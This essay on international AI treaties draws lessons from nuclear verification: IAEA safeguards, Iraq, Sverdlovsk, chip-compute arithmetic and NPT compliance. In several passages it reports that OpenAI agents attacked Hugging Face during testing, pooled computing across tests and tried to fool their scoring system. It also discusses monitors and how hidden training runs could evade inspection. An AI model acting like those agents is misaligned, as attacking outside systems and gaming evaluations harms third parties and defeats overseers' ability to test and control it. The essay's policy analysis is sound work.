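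A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had been careless with a controllable technology, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against misbehaviour nobody has seen before. A hundredfold reduction in failures also leaves a lot of risk when companies run huge numbers of agents. If, for illustration, one run in a hundred went wrong without safeguards, one in ten thousand would go wrong with them, or a hundred in every million.

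Neither set of findings can settle what a far more capable system would do. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore still be pre-emptive, though a treaty on AI agents would not. The NPT also responded partly to a demonstrated danger and partly to a predicted one, but predicting the spread of a familiar weapon was a much smaller step than predicting that a failure OpenAI contained within weeks will become one that nobody can contain. The incidents most directly support better isolation, monitoring and reporting, which companies could adopt without giving up the pursuit of superintelligence.

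### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" through action inside companies, among companies and governments, and eventually between countries, including China. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace. He attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack, to evidence that people had tried to use Claude for bioweapons research, and to growing public anxiety.

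The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories promise internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits while they train and deploy models, but the accord does not legally compel them to keep these promises. Mahmood worries that it may be little more than a cover for companies that want to cut loss-making investment.

By early December OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed something closer to a real limit. Developers would agree on common capability levels and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Fauchet, an engineering professor, supports the limits but thinks that voluntary ones would reward whoever ignored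 them. He wants companies to agree on limits first and then take them to governments, including China's.

In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue and to report incidents to each other. On 2 November, Mahmood described American policy hawks who want an AI safety accord with China, perhaps modelled on Cold War arms control, but not yet. By some estimates, American companies are six to twelve months ahead. Policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before they negotiate, so that Beijing would prefer a deal soon to a worse one later.

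That plan should alarm anyone who thinks the danger is close. Even if Chinese companies stopped improving altogether, their lag would grow by only one month each month, so a two-year lead would take at least another 12 to 18 months to build. Mahmood also doubts that the plan fits the history of arms control, in which rivals have usually made deals as equals or after one side decided it could not win. Beijing has its own reasons to talk, however. China's spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule.

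These responses came within five months of the attack, far faster than the treaties of the nuclear age, but they are promises, proposals and talks. Panda and LaRoche would predict roughly this from a demonstration that frightened specialists more than the public.

### Agreeing now on what would trigger a pause

Governments that cannot agree on whether AI is dangerous might still agree on what they would do if it proved to be. A conditional treaty takes advantage of this by setting limits now that bind only when something specified happens. In March 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the existing proposals for AI agreements and suggested a treaty of this kind. It would work as follows:

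1. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a threshold for the computation used in training. They can revise it later.
2. Any developer that exceeds the threshold must accept audits. The institutes, or other public bodies, examine the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the developer's security and management.
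3. If the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the governments that belong to the treaty make the developer pause.

Crossing the threshold therefore triggers scrutiny, with a pause only if that scrutiny leads to an adverse finding. Scholefield and colleagues do not choose a number for the threshold, but the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They would ideally apply the rules to both military and civilian models, and they think the treaty could work only if the United States and China joined.

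A government that doubts the danger can expect to lose less by signing such a treaty than by signing an outright ban. Suppose it values its loss from a pause at C and puts the probability that the institutes will ever order one at q. Its expected loss from signing is then about qC plus the expense of the audits. If q is 5 per cent, the pause adds only a twentieth of C. A government that thinks the danger is real expects the pause to happen and values the treaty for that reason. The two can sign the same text because they disagree about whether a pause will be ordered.

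But a government that signs because it expects the restriction never to apply may look for a way out when it does, as Germany did with the ban on gas shells. An AI trigger could make this worse, since the capabilities that make a model dangerous can also make it valuable. The pause would take effect just when the developer and its government had the most to lose from it.

Scholefield and colleagues also concede that even their treaty may first require people to see the risk differently, because the public may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want companies to be required to report incidents. The July attack supports this proposal. An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July,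 four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

### What could go wrong with a trigger

Tests of AI models may not be reliable enough to base a treaty on. Scholefield and colleagues call the evaluation of AI models an immature science, in which rewording a question can change a result significantly. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who has pointed out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice to make a weapon. A developer facing a pause could therefore nearly always argue that the test proved too little. Righetti would design tests by working backwards from a result that would persuade politicians.

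The agents in July spent much of their effort trying to fool the system that scored them. If future models succeed, test results may never trigger a treaty that relies on them. The attack also happened during a test, before any release, so a dangerous model could do damage while the institutes were still testing it.

A threshold based on training computation can also miss dangerous models. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a threshold that negotiators review annually will be three times too high by the next review. Specialists also disagree about whether to count the computation a model uses after training. That computation mattered in July, when the agents behind the attack used an extraordinary amount of reasoning and pooled the computing power of separate tests.

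National institutes would also have to judge their own country's companies. They may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed at home, so each government would have to trust its rival's institute to report a dangerous result about the rival's own leading company. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

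Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is more concerned that a trigger will come too late. She proposes that the two countries agree on early signs of danger, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or a sharp move towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities. When these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached the dangerous ability. Two of the signs had arguably appeared by the time she wrote in mid-September, one in the July attack and the other in Astra's rating. Negotiators would have to set numerical thresholds for such signs, and each side would want thresholds that its own companies had not yet reached.

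Meeting an agreement's trigger condition also leads only to the actions the agreement requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a company's conditional promise to itself. When Astra met the condition, the framework required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model two days after announcing its rating. The safeguards may have been adequate, but a treaty with a similar clause would not have stopped the release.

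Scholefield and colleagues leave it unclear who must prove what. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. With current testing, many models could not be shown to be either safe or dangerous. Under Pachocki's proposal, the limit would stay in place in such cases until developers reach the milestone. That protects better against an undetected danger, but a government that doubts the danger would have to accept the limit from the start, which a conditional treaty was supposed to avoid.

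## Whether a violation could be detected in time

A government that stops its own companies from training larger AI systems needs to know that its rivals have stopped too, and to detect any secret project before it succeeds. The IAEA has worked on the nuclear version of this problem for more than half a century.

### How safeguards work

A country under full safeguards first declares its nuclear material and describes the facilities that handle it. If it decides to build a new plant, it must give the IAEA the design, so that inspectors can check the finished building against it. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors check these accounts against the government's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to confirm that it is there, a process the IAEA compares to a bank audit. They also take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared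 plutonium or enriched uranium.

Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not stop them from opening it. According to the IAEA, its inspectors carried out 2,975 field verifications in a single year. The agency had 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, with 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras in place. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes an annual cycle that ends with the agency drawing a conclusion about whether each country is keeping its obligations.

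The accounts never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. Up to 80 kg could then disappear without showing up in the accounts, and 8 kg might be enough for a bomb. At a plant like that, inspectors depend heavily on the cameras, seals and design checks.

### How fast is fast enough?

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The 2001 edition also gives targets for how soon inspectors should detect that material is missing.

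| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

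Under the 2001 edition, detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the target can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that nothing is undeclared. The estimates of conversion time are cautious because they assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

Even so, every target is at least as long as the slowest estimated conversion time, and the target for metal is about three times as long. A country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection might finish the bomb parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the next inspection. Other governments would then have only the time it took to move the material and assemble the bomb, which conversion time does not include. The targets deter a country that cannot be sure of doing everything quickly and getting it right the first time, but they never guaranteed detection in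 time.

Inspectors also cannot measure everything, so they check a random sample. Under the 2001 rules, the sample should have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a diversion where the agency wants a high probability of detection, and a 20 per cent chance where it accepts a low one. The agency usually keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less. If inspectors ran one test at the 5 per cent level each year at all 1,353 locations, they would get about 68 false alarms a year even if every operator were honest. Inspectors of AI companies would face the same trade-off between missing violations and accusing honest companies, and they would start without decades of data on what innocent work looks like.

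### Iraq's other buildings

Most of these methods apply to what a country has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme during the 1980s while it belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on the programme in undeclared buildings on the same site.

The scale of the programme came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept UN inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq's declaration that April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but omitted its main enrichment plants and weapons laboratories, according to an IAEA text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and was worth perhaps $5–10 billion. They judged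 that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb.

Safeguards on declared material worked better, although Iraq never fully tested them. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The IAEA later called this plan a blatant and readily detectable violation. Allied bombing damaged the installations before Iraq could carry out the plan. No safeguarded fuel went missing, but it is not known whether inspectors would have noticed a diversion in time.

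Governments responded to the failure with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more, including some buildings that hold no nuclear material, and inspectors can visit those buildings. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had this authority. That is plausible because inspectors already visited Tuwaitha. They would have had more trouble finding the enrichment plants elsewhere, unless another country's intelligence service had told them where to look.

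The improved IAEA system has a good record so far. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well governments have verified non-proliferation agreements, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each of the three has had no known major failure. The older IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though each country involved was discovered or gave up before it had a weapon.

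That record covers only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Even if inspectors had caught three attempts out of three, the true chance of catching one could still be as low as 37 per cent, because a system with that detection rate would catch three in a row about one time in twenty. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody has discovered.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet government expanded its germ weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

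In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the laboratory and said so, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation believable, and nobody outside the Soviet Union had the right to inspect the site. The head of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

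Biology resembles AI more closely than plutonium does. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, so finding the equipment does not prove a violation. The accident at Sverdlovsk also shows that a warning may achieve little when nobody can investigate it. A closed country could explain away an AI accident just as easily.

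Members of the convention spent years in the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies. Critics of AI verification make the same two objections.

### The sum for chips

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. How long a cheat would need to reach the cap is the nearest thing that AI has to a conversion time:

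days to reach the cap = cap ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train in an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips do useful work half the time. They call this realistic but optimistic. The sum also assumes that the chips can work together efficiently and that nothing breaks. For a cluster at the threshold, it comes to

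10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 86,400) ≈ 731 days,

or two years. Ten thousand chips would take about 28 hours. Both times double if the developer uses the more precise 16-bit format.

Better algorithms shorten the time a violator needs to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation required falls threefold each year. At that rate, a violator could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with a ninth of the computation in two years and an eighty-first in four.

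| H100s in the cluster | Time needed today | With two years of better algorithms | With four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 81 days | 9 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 13 days | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 31 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 hours | 21 minutes |

The draft counts in H100-equivalents, so faster chips would not change the table, but they would make 16 H100s' worth of computing cheaper. Algorithms might also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

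An inspector who came once a month, the IAEA's target for plutonium, could miss a 28-hour run completely. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at every declared site, but monitoring would start late because governments would have 120 days to find and declare their clusters. In that time, 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which data centres of that size would have to be declared within about 40 days, which would cut the number of operations possible before declaration to a third.

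Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so MIRI put its cap at a level where it thinks models are still harmless. A violator that reached the cap would still be short of superintelligence, and the gap between the cap and real danger would give inspectors extra time, though nobody can say how much. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, 10,000 chips would take 117 days to reach it with today's algorithms. Inspectors who found the chips within a month would catch the training run about a quarter of the way to that level.

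### Could anyone hide the chips?

A cheat must first get the chips, which may take much longer than the training run. Buying thousands of chips and constructing and powering a building for them leaves many traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to look for these traces, including satellite and infrared images, information from companies that supply data centres, social media posts about construction, and inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms meant for undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies already use close equivalents of most of these methods.

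Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Clusters that are hard to find are also slow, which is the best reason to think that an AI treaty could be verified. With today's algorithms, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

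This advantage would not last if algorithms kept improving. After two more years of progress at the same rate, 1,000 chips could do the equivalent in 130 days, and after four years in about two weeks. Verification would be far easier for a treaty signed soon than for the same treaty signed in 2030, unless governments also managed to stop research on algorithms.

Critics doubt that even large clusters are so easy to find. A government could put a data centre in a bunker on a military base with its own power supply. Intelligence agencies have spent decades learning to spot nuclear sites but have little experience finding AI sites. Iraq's nuclear programme left a large physical trail for ten years, with far more buildings and workers than a data centre needs.

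Using several methods together would help. If a hidden cluster had an even chance of escaping each of six independent methods, its chance of escaping all six would be under 2 per cent. But the methods would not be independent, because a government that kept visitors, satellites and journalists away from one base would defeat several of them at once. The methods would also not be equally good. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating verification tools as equal, so a long list of them proves little by itself.

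### Watching the declared chips

At a declared data centre, inspectors would know where the chips were but would have to find out what the chips were being used for. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections, which would let a company serve its customers but make large-scale training impractical. They could also ask the company to declare its computing jobs, then rerun some of those jobs themselves to see whether the results matched.

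Rerunning jobs works like the IAEA's sampling. If inspectors reran one job in a hundred, chosen at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one job from a forbidden training run disguised as 300 ordinary jobs. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false declaration, which nobody has shown to be true when a determined government is trying to deceive inspectors.

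Much of the equipment already exists, but nobody has combined it into a system that two rival governments would trust:

| Method | In nuclear verification | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Routine | In use; effective mainly against large sites |
| Cameras and guarded gates | Routine | Standard in data centres; joint monitoring only proposed |
| Registers of chips, with serial numbers | Routine for nuclear material | Proposed |
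| Limits on connections between chips | No close equivalent | Proposed |
| Rerunning declared work | Measuring samples of material | Proposed |
| Monitoring built into chips | Unattended sensors | Proposed; secure versions probably two to five years away |

Joint monitoring of what goes in and out of a data centre is the closest to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible within two years, citing the arrangements under START. Monitoring built into chips is the furthest from ready. Scher and colleagues think current technology has security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that a working large-scale system could take a few years of intense effort to build.

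Monitoring training would also miss much of what AI systems do. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. Eleven months later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack took place while the agents were running, so an inspector who checked only for illegal training could have watched their chips throughout and found nothing to report.

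### Inspectors and secrets

Inspectors at a civilian reactor learn little that could hurt the country that owns it, but a data centre may hold a company's most valuable software, or an intelligence agency's files on the government that sent the inspectors. It is hard to imagine American or Chinese intelligence agencies letting inspectors from the other country examine their computers.

Baker thinks governments have managed comparable problems before. Nearly every country told the IAEA where its civilian nuclear facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But someone with enough access to a data centre might leave with a copy of the model, whereas an inspector can't copy a missile just by knowing where it is. Baker's argument therefore depends on engineers first developing secure ways to inspect chips without revealing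 what is on them.

Cryptography could provide those methods, according to an article in the online magazine Lawfare. A data centre could run an agreed test on its private data and give inspectors only the result, along with a way to confirm that it had run the right test on the right data. Inspectors could then learn that a training run was below the cap without seeing the model. The technique could greatly reduce the secrecy problem at declared sites, but it could not reveal undeclared ones, and inspectors would still have to visit a military base to settle a suspicion about it.

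### Algorithms leave no trace

A better training method can fit in a few pages of notes or on any laptop. It has no weight and gives off no heat, so the draft treaty's ban on research is much harder to verify than the limits on chips, which depend on that ban.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) agrees with the pessimists, because nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, whereas AI has no equivalent test that reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. Attempts to read a model's intentions from its internal workings do not yet convince the whole field. This is a strong objection to any rule about how dangerous a model may be, but a weaker one to a rule about computation, since inspectors can count chips and measure the power they use.

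To enforce a research ban, Scher and colleagues would monitor people instead. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to do such research, few enough to interview and track. Inspectors would also examine the code for medium-sized training runs and allow only techniques on an approved list. A new method in that code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

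The history is discouraging. Iraq and the Soviet Union each kept programmes secret for years, even though these involved as many people as the proposal by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Defectors eventually talked, and researchers in a democracy can talk more easily than Soviet biologists could. But a verification system that depends on defectors may not detect a violation in time, and a secret team that already had the chips might need only a few dozen people.

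Auditors inside AI companies could see some of what a chip count misses. Three outside investigators learned a great deal about the July attack in six days at OpenAI, largely by reading the agents' messages to one another. Permanent auditors could follow research plans, read internal messages and talk to staff. They would be most useful against a company that broke rules its government wanted to enforce. A government running a secret project would hide it from them or put it somewhere without auditors.

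### Problems that better instruments would not solve

Baker is optimistic only about training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments have already handled with nuclear weapons. He estimates that inspections would have a direct cost similar to or lower than that of nuclear non-proliferation. He recommends starting with a limited system that could expand, because all the strongest nuclear systems replaced weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

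This is reasonable advice if early mistakes are survivable. The IAEA could improve after Iraq because somebody had stopped Iraq in time, but on MIRI's assumptions, AI inspectors would have to be good from the start. Baker also warns that governments may be less willing to pay for AI verification, since most still treat AI as a fairly low security priority.

Panda and his co-author James McKeon think that people who use nuclear verification as a model for AI often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while American and Russian inspectors checked whether a rival was keeping to agreed limits on its weapons. An AI treaty between the United States and China would need both, since each government would want to check the other's compliance and would also have to make its own companies comply.

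They also write that politics has done more than technology to hold back nuclear verification. A good example is the 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit much like a cap on FLOP. American officials doubted that distant instruments could tell a legal explosion from one slightly over the limit, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, two years after the United States and the Soviet Union had each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

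Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts. The United States and China could go further and run a version of the 1988 experiment with AI chips. Each would hide a small, harmless training run among the ordinary work of one of its data centres and invite the other's specialists to find it. If the specialists failed, both governments would know before relying on a treaty for their safety.

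## What happened to violators, and whether the treaties caused restraint

Detecting a violation achieves little unless somebody stops the violator. The nuclear record supports the case for an AI treaty only if the NPT changed what governments did. Some countries may have signed because they never wanted the bomb, and others may have given it up because a stronger country forced them to.

### Forecasts that did not come true

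Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear states drew on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. According to Asterisk, McNamara named only eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon afterwards, because the cost of a bomb might fall to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

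Four states already had the bomb, so McNamara's list of eight candidates implied twelve by 1973. Only China and Israel had built it by then, which made six. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa later made six warheads, so half of his candidates eventually armed themselves. He was more wrong about the countries he did not name, of which only Pakistan and North Korea have built the bomb.

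The treaty explains little of the first part of this gap. By the end of 1973 it had been in force for less than four years, and the forecast was already wrong by six countries. The forecasters had also made the doubtful assumption that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the ability had yet resisted the temptation. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with both the means and a motive, and most of them did not build a bomb.

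So the forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. They may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted, since fear that many countries would get nuclear weapons was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating.

### Why countries stopped

Governments that gave up nuclear weapons programmes did so for different reasons, and many belonged to the NPT while their programmes were running.

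| Country | What it did | Position under the NPT | What seems to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Research from the 1940s to the 1960s | Treaty not yet in force | Cost and opposition at home |
| South Korea | Programme in the 1970s | Signed in 1968, ratified in 1975 | American threats and guarantees |
| Taiwan | Secret work in the 1970s and 1980s | Says it is bound by the treaty | American pressure |
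| Iraq | A reactor, then a secret weapons programme | Member | Israeli air strike in 1981; war and UN inspectors in 1991 |
| Syria | Secret reactor | Member | Israeli air strike in 2007 |
| Libya | Secret programme | Member | American and British pressure; renounced in 2003 |
| South Africa | Six warheads | Joined in 1991, after dismantling them | Political change at home and abroad |

Sweden is the clearest case of a country that decided against nuclear weapons for its own reasons. Its officers had wanted a bomb to deter a Soviet invasion, but the program would have taken money from conventional forces, and many politicians in the governing party opposed it. By the time the NPT opened for signature, the government had largely abandoned the idea, so it gave up very little by signing.

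South Korea's President Park Chung-hee began a nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and he arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. He cancelled the purchase after American officials told him it would endanger the whole relationship between the two countries. The United States had also pressed South Korea to ratify the NPT, so the effect of the treaty is hard to separate from the effect of American pressure.

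Taiwan was even more dependent on the United States. A Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America in 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia and Japan had also considered or begun programmes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). All five depended on American protection.

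Military force has a mixed record. Israel destroyed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack also pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort. That effort ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, so the most complete defeat of an NPT violator was largely a by-product of a war about something else.

The treaty's defenders see it as working alongside other restraints. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that inspections and declarations make cheating riskier by giving governments information about their neighbours, and that domestic politics in member countries also helps to keep them compliant. It notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Carl Robichaud,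 in his Asterisk essay, thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats.

These causes probably strengthened one another. A government that wants to punish a nuclear programme needs a reason that other governments will accept, and a broken promise is a better reason than suspicion alone. But if the treaty works by helping governments apply pressure, it is less useful where nobody is able to apply it.

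### Measuring the treaty's effect

A simple count makes the NPT look extraordinarily effective. It has 191 parties, according to the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, and 186 of them joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. North Korea, which the UN still counts as a party, is the only one of those 186 (about half of 1 per cent) that now has nuclear weapons. Of the four countries that never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and South Sudan does not.

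Comparing countries inside and outside the treaty provides almost no evidence that the treaty caused restraint. Israel built its bomb before the treaty existed. India and Pakistan stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building one. Staying out of the treaty therefore does not explain why these three countries have the bomb.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters because governments usually keep to their treaties. They called a treaty deep if it makes its members act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argued that deep treaties need heavier punishment because they are more tempting to break.

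Put as a rough formula, a government tempted to cheat will comply only if

G ≤ π × P,

where G is what it would gain by cheating, P is the cost of being punished, and π is the chance that punishment follows. If P is 10, a treaty that leaves a cheat 2 better off needs only a 20 per cent chance of punishment. One that leaves him 9 better off needs 90 per cent, and if he would gain 12, even certain punishment is too weak. The same text can be shallow for one member and deep for another, as the NPT was for Sweden and South Korea.

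What a government would do without a treaty may also depend on its neighbours. A government that would build the bomb only if the country next door did needs reassurance more than punishment. A treaty that provides that reassurance can change what both countries do, even though neither has a strong wish to cheat. Downs and his co-authors were mainly concerned with governments that would gain by cheating while the others complied, so their argument does not rule this out.

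Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used yearly data on which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons, and estimated each country's general willingness to accept treaty commitments from its record of joining other treaties. NPT members were less likely to pursue weapons than non-members that had looked about equally willing. This is better evidence than a simple count, but a country that readily joins treaties can still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour, and the comparison would miss that.

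Other researchers have reached different answers. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a table by Fuhrmann and Lupu that covers 13 quantitative studies with varied results, and questions whether statistics can settle the issue. One good reason for doubt is that nearly every country has joined, leaving few non-members for comparison. Non-members may also have changed their behaviour because of the treaty, for example when exporters stopped selling to them. And the treaty entered into force in 1970, the main suppliers began coordinating their exports in 1974, and the United States hardened its policy in 1976, so any later drop in new programmes could have at least three causes.

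Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller attributes the decline to an American policy of 1976 that made military and economic support conditional on not seeking the bomb.

Miller's article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why US sanctions policy looks less effective than it was. He analysed nuclear programmes around the world from 1950 to 2000, and the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions to stop them. Sanctions rarely halted an existing programme, but the countries with most to lose from them mostly never started one, so the record doesn't count them as successes. For example, if ten governments are tempted and the threat of sanctions deters the eight that depend on American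 trade and protection, the record will include only the two that went ahead and continued under sanctions. Sanctions will appear to have failed both times they were used, although the threat worked in eight cases out of ten.

In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller adds the exception that a threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Julia MacDonald, reviewing his later book for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, found his evidence about sanctions convincing. Dependence on Washington explains restraint in many of the countries that the forecasters had worried about most, but it cannot explain every case, since Sweden was neutral and Libya was hostile.

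The record of treaties in other fields is not encouraging either. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make other treaties, including those on security, more effective. These studies face the same selection problem as those of the NPT, because governments may accept strong enforcement mainly when they already care about the outcome.

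Trade treaties also have an advantage in enforcement that would be hard to copy. A country that breaks a trade rule can expect its partners to raise tariffs against it, and they can lower them once it complies. The punishment is also quick and roughly proportionate. No similar punishment exists for a government that has just built a nuclear bomb, let alone one that has built a superintelligence.

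### North Korea kept its bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement until 1992. IAEA inspectors analysed samples that year and found signs that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, a day before its departure would have taken effect.

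In 1994 American officials prepared plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but they feared a war in which North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul. Instead they made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It argued that it needed to wait only one more day, because it had served the rest of its three months' notice ten years earlier.

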